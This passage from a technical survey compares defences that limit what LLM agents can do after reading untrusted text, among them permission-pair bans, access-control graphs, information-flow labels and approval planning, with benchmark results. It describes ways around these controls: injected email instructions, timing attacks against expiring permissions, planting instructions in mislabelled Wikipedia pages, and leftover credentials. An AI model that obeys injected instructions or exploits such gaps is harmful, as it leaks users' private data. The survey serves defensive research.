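*AGENTCAP* uses simpler bans, which apply to pairs of permissions. Its policy for a customer service assistant with eight permissions forbids six of the 28 possible pairs, and its policy for a banking assistant with 11 permissions forbids nine of 55. Before anyone uses the assistant, a program checks that no allowed pair combines sensitive data with outside communication, and looks for rules that conflict. It found that the customer service assistant could never delete a customer's record, because it first had to obtain a permission that the policy didn't allow it to hold together with the deletion permission.

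Banning pairs is stricter than Meta's rule. *AGENTCAP* converts any ban on holding three permissions together into bans on each pair, so a developer can't use it to allow any two of Meta's properties while forbidding all three together.

It may be weaker over time, however, because the paper describes the bans as covering permissions held concurrently, and permissions can be very short-lived, such as 30 seconds for sending money. If an expired permission no longer counts, an assistant could read a secret, wait for that permission to expire and then send the secret. A separate check reduces this risk by rejecting sensitive arguments, such as a payment's recipient, if they come only from untrusted text.

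SEAgent, published by Ji and colleagues in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets rules that the programs it governs can't change. Each tool has labels for properties such as whether its results are trusted, whether they contain personal data and how much harm the tool could do. While the assistant works, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others, and looks for forbidden paths in it.

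One rule blocks any path from an untrusted outside source to a tool that makes changes of moderate or high sensitivity. Meta's rule allows this pair. Another rule blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. Because the rules apply to whole paths, an untrusted agent can't get around them by sending a request through a trusted one.

Both systems did well on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks:

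| System | AgentDojo attacks, before and after | InjecAgent attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap with GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 23.2% → 8.6% |
| AgentCap with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 12.0% → 0% |
| SEAgent | 39.1% → 0% | 7–80%, depending on the type → 0% |

The AgentCap figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the banned pairs contributed. Some of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't check or fields that nobody had labeled as untrusted. Without an attack, the share of AgentDojo jobs completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Nobody has tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to its rules.

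SEAgent's zeros are expected, since its rules forbid the paths these attacks take. It is less clear how much the rules would interfere with legitimate work. Ji and colleagues found only two false alarms, but they measured them on a different benchmark, API-Bank, and didn't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the same rules would block. For example, the rule on personal data would stop a user from emailing a medical record to a doctor unless the administrator had changed it to ask for confirmation.

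### Following the data itself

All these designs restrict a whole session after one risky read, even if the assistant never uses what it read. Information-flow tracking is more precise because it labels each piece of data and carries the labels over to anything made from it.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

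Their system, FIDES, checks the labels before the assistant acts. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarize emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. If the manager may read all those emails, FIDES can let the assistant send it. If a hostile email contains an instruction to send a message to an outsider, FIDES blocks the message because the instruction is untrusted and the outsider isn't an allowed reader.

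FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the text under a name such as "email 1", and the planning model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents. If planning requires a fact from the email, a second model with no tools can extract it in a fixed format. FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo with its policies turned on, but hiding text was not enough by itself, because attacks still succeeded with the policies off.

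Labels are hard to carry through a language model because it rewrites its input. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) records sensitive values as tools return them, so it can recognize a phone number from the contact list that later appears in a calendar note. A salary is harder to follow if the model turns it into "she earns more than her manager". *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that data can also influence a decision without appearing in the result, or return in a later session through the assistant's memory. Its tool detects more of these routes than FIDES does, but it works offline, so it is better suited to finding leaks than blocking them. FIDES avoids the problem by assuming that a model's output depends on everything the model read, which is safer but restricts more of the assistant's work.

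### Tasks that need all three properties

The main objection to these limits is that ordinary work often needs the combinations they restrict. An email assistant reads strangers' messages, has access to private ones and sends replies. A developer moving private code to a public project would also hit the limit in elastic least privilege if the assistant had read a public bug report. Starting a new session wouldn't help if it needed the same three capabilities. Meta admits that background jobs are especially hard to fit into its rule because nobody is there to approve actions.

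A developer can sometimes split the job between two models. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. It passes each report to a second model, which has no file access, network access or other permissions, and which checks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. Ordinary code turns the second model's reply into one of three fixed words, and only that word reaches the agent. If a report hijacks the second model, it can produce the wrong word but can't pass on an instruction. This works for sorting reports but not for drafting a reply, which needs more than one word from the customer's message.

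Otherwise, a person has to approve something. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reduce the number of approvals with Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model knows the rules. If a user's email contains ten tasks, Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email instead of asking about each of the ten actions. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks an older OpenAI model, o3-mini, finished without any approval:

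| Design | Finished without approval |
|---|---|
| Approval for every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Approval only when labels break a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Better tracking can therefore reduce prompts as well as risk, but many tasks still need a person. The study assumed that people would reject every malicious action, which most of the testers in Anthropic's study failed to do. Trusting a whole email is also a bigger decision than approving one action, because if the user misses a hidden eleventh task, Prudentia will treat it as trusted too.

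### Wrong labels and hidden credentials

Every design in this section depends on someone labeling tools or data correctly. Both of SEAgent's false alarms involved Wikipedia, which was labeled untrusted. SEAgent stopped the assistant when it looked something up there and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, so an attacker could put instructions in an article and SEAgent would let the assistant act on them.

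An error in the other direction is harder to notice, because nothing gets blocked. If an administrator forgets that an image-loading tool can contact outside servers, the ceiling lets the assistant combine that tool with private files and text from strangers. Ji and colleagues had a language model suggest labels and a person correct them. Parkinson and colleagues propose also comparing the labels with each tool's declared scopes and, where possible, its code.

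Elastic least privilege measures only the permissions its issuer has granted, so its count can also miss leftover credentials, such as a connector's old token or a developer's saved GitHub sign-in. Parkinson and colleagues assume that everything the assistant does passes through the issuer, which they consider their most demanding assumption. An owner who wants to rely on the ceiling must first move those credentials out of the assistant's reach.
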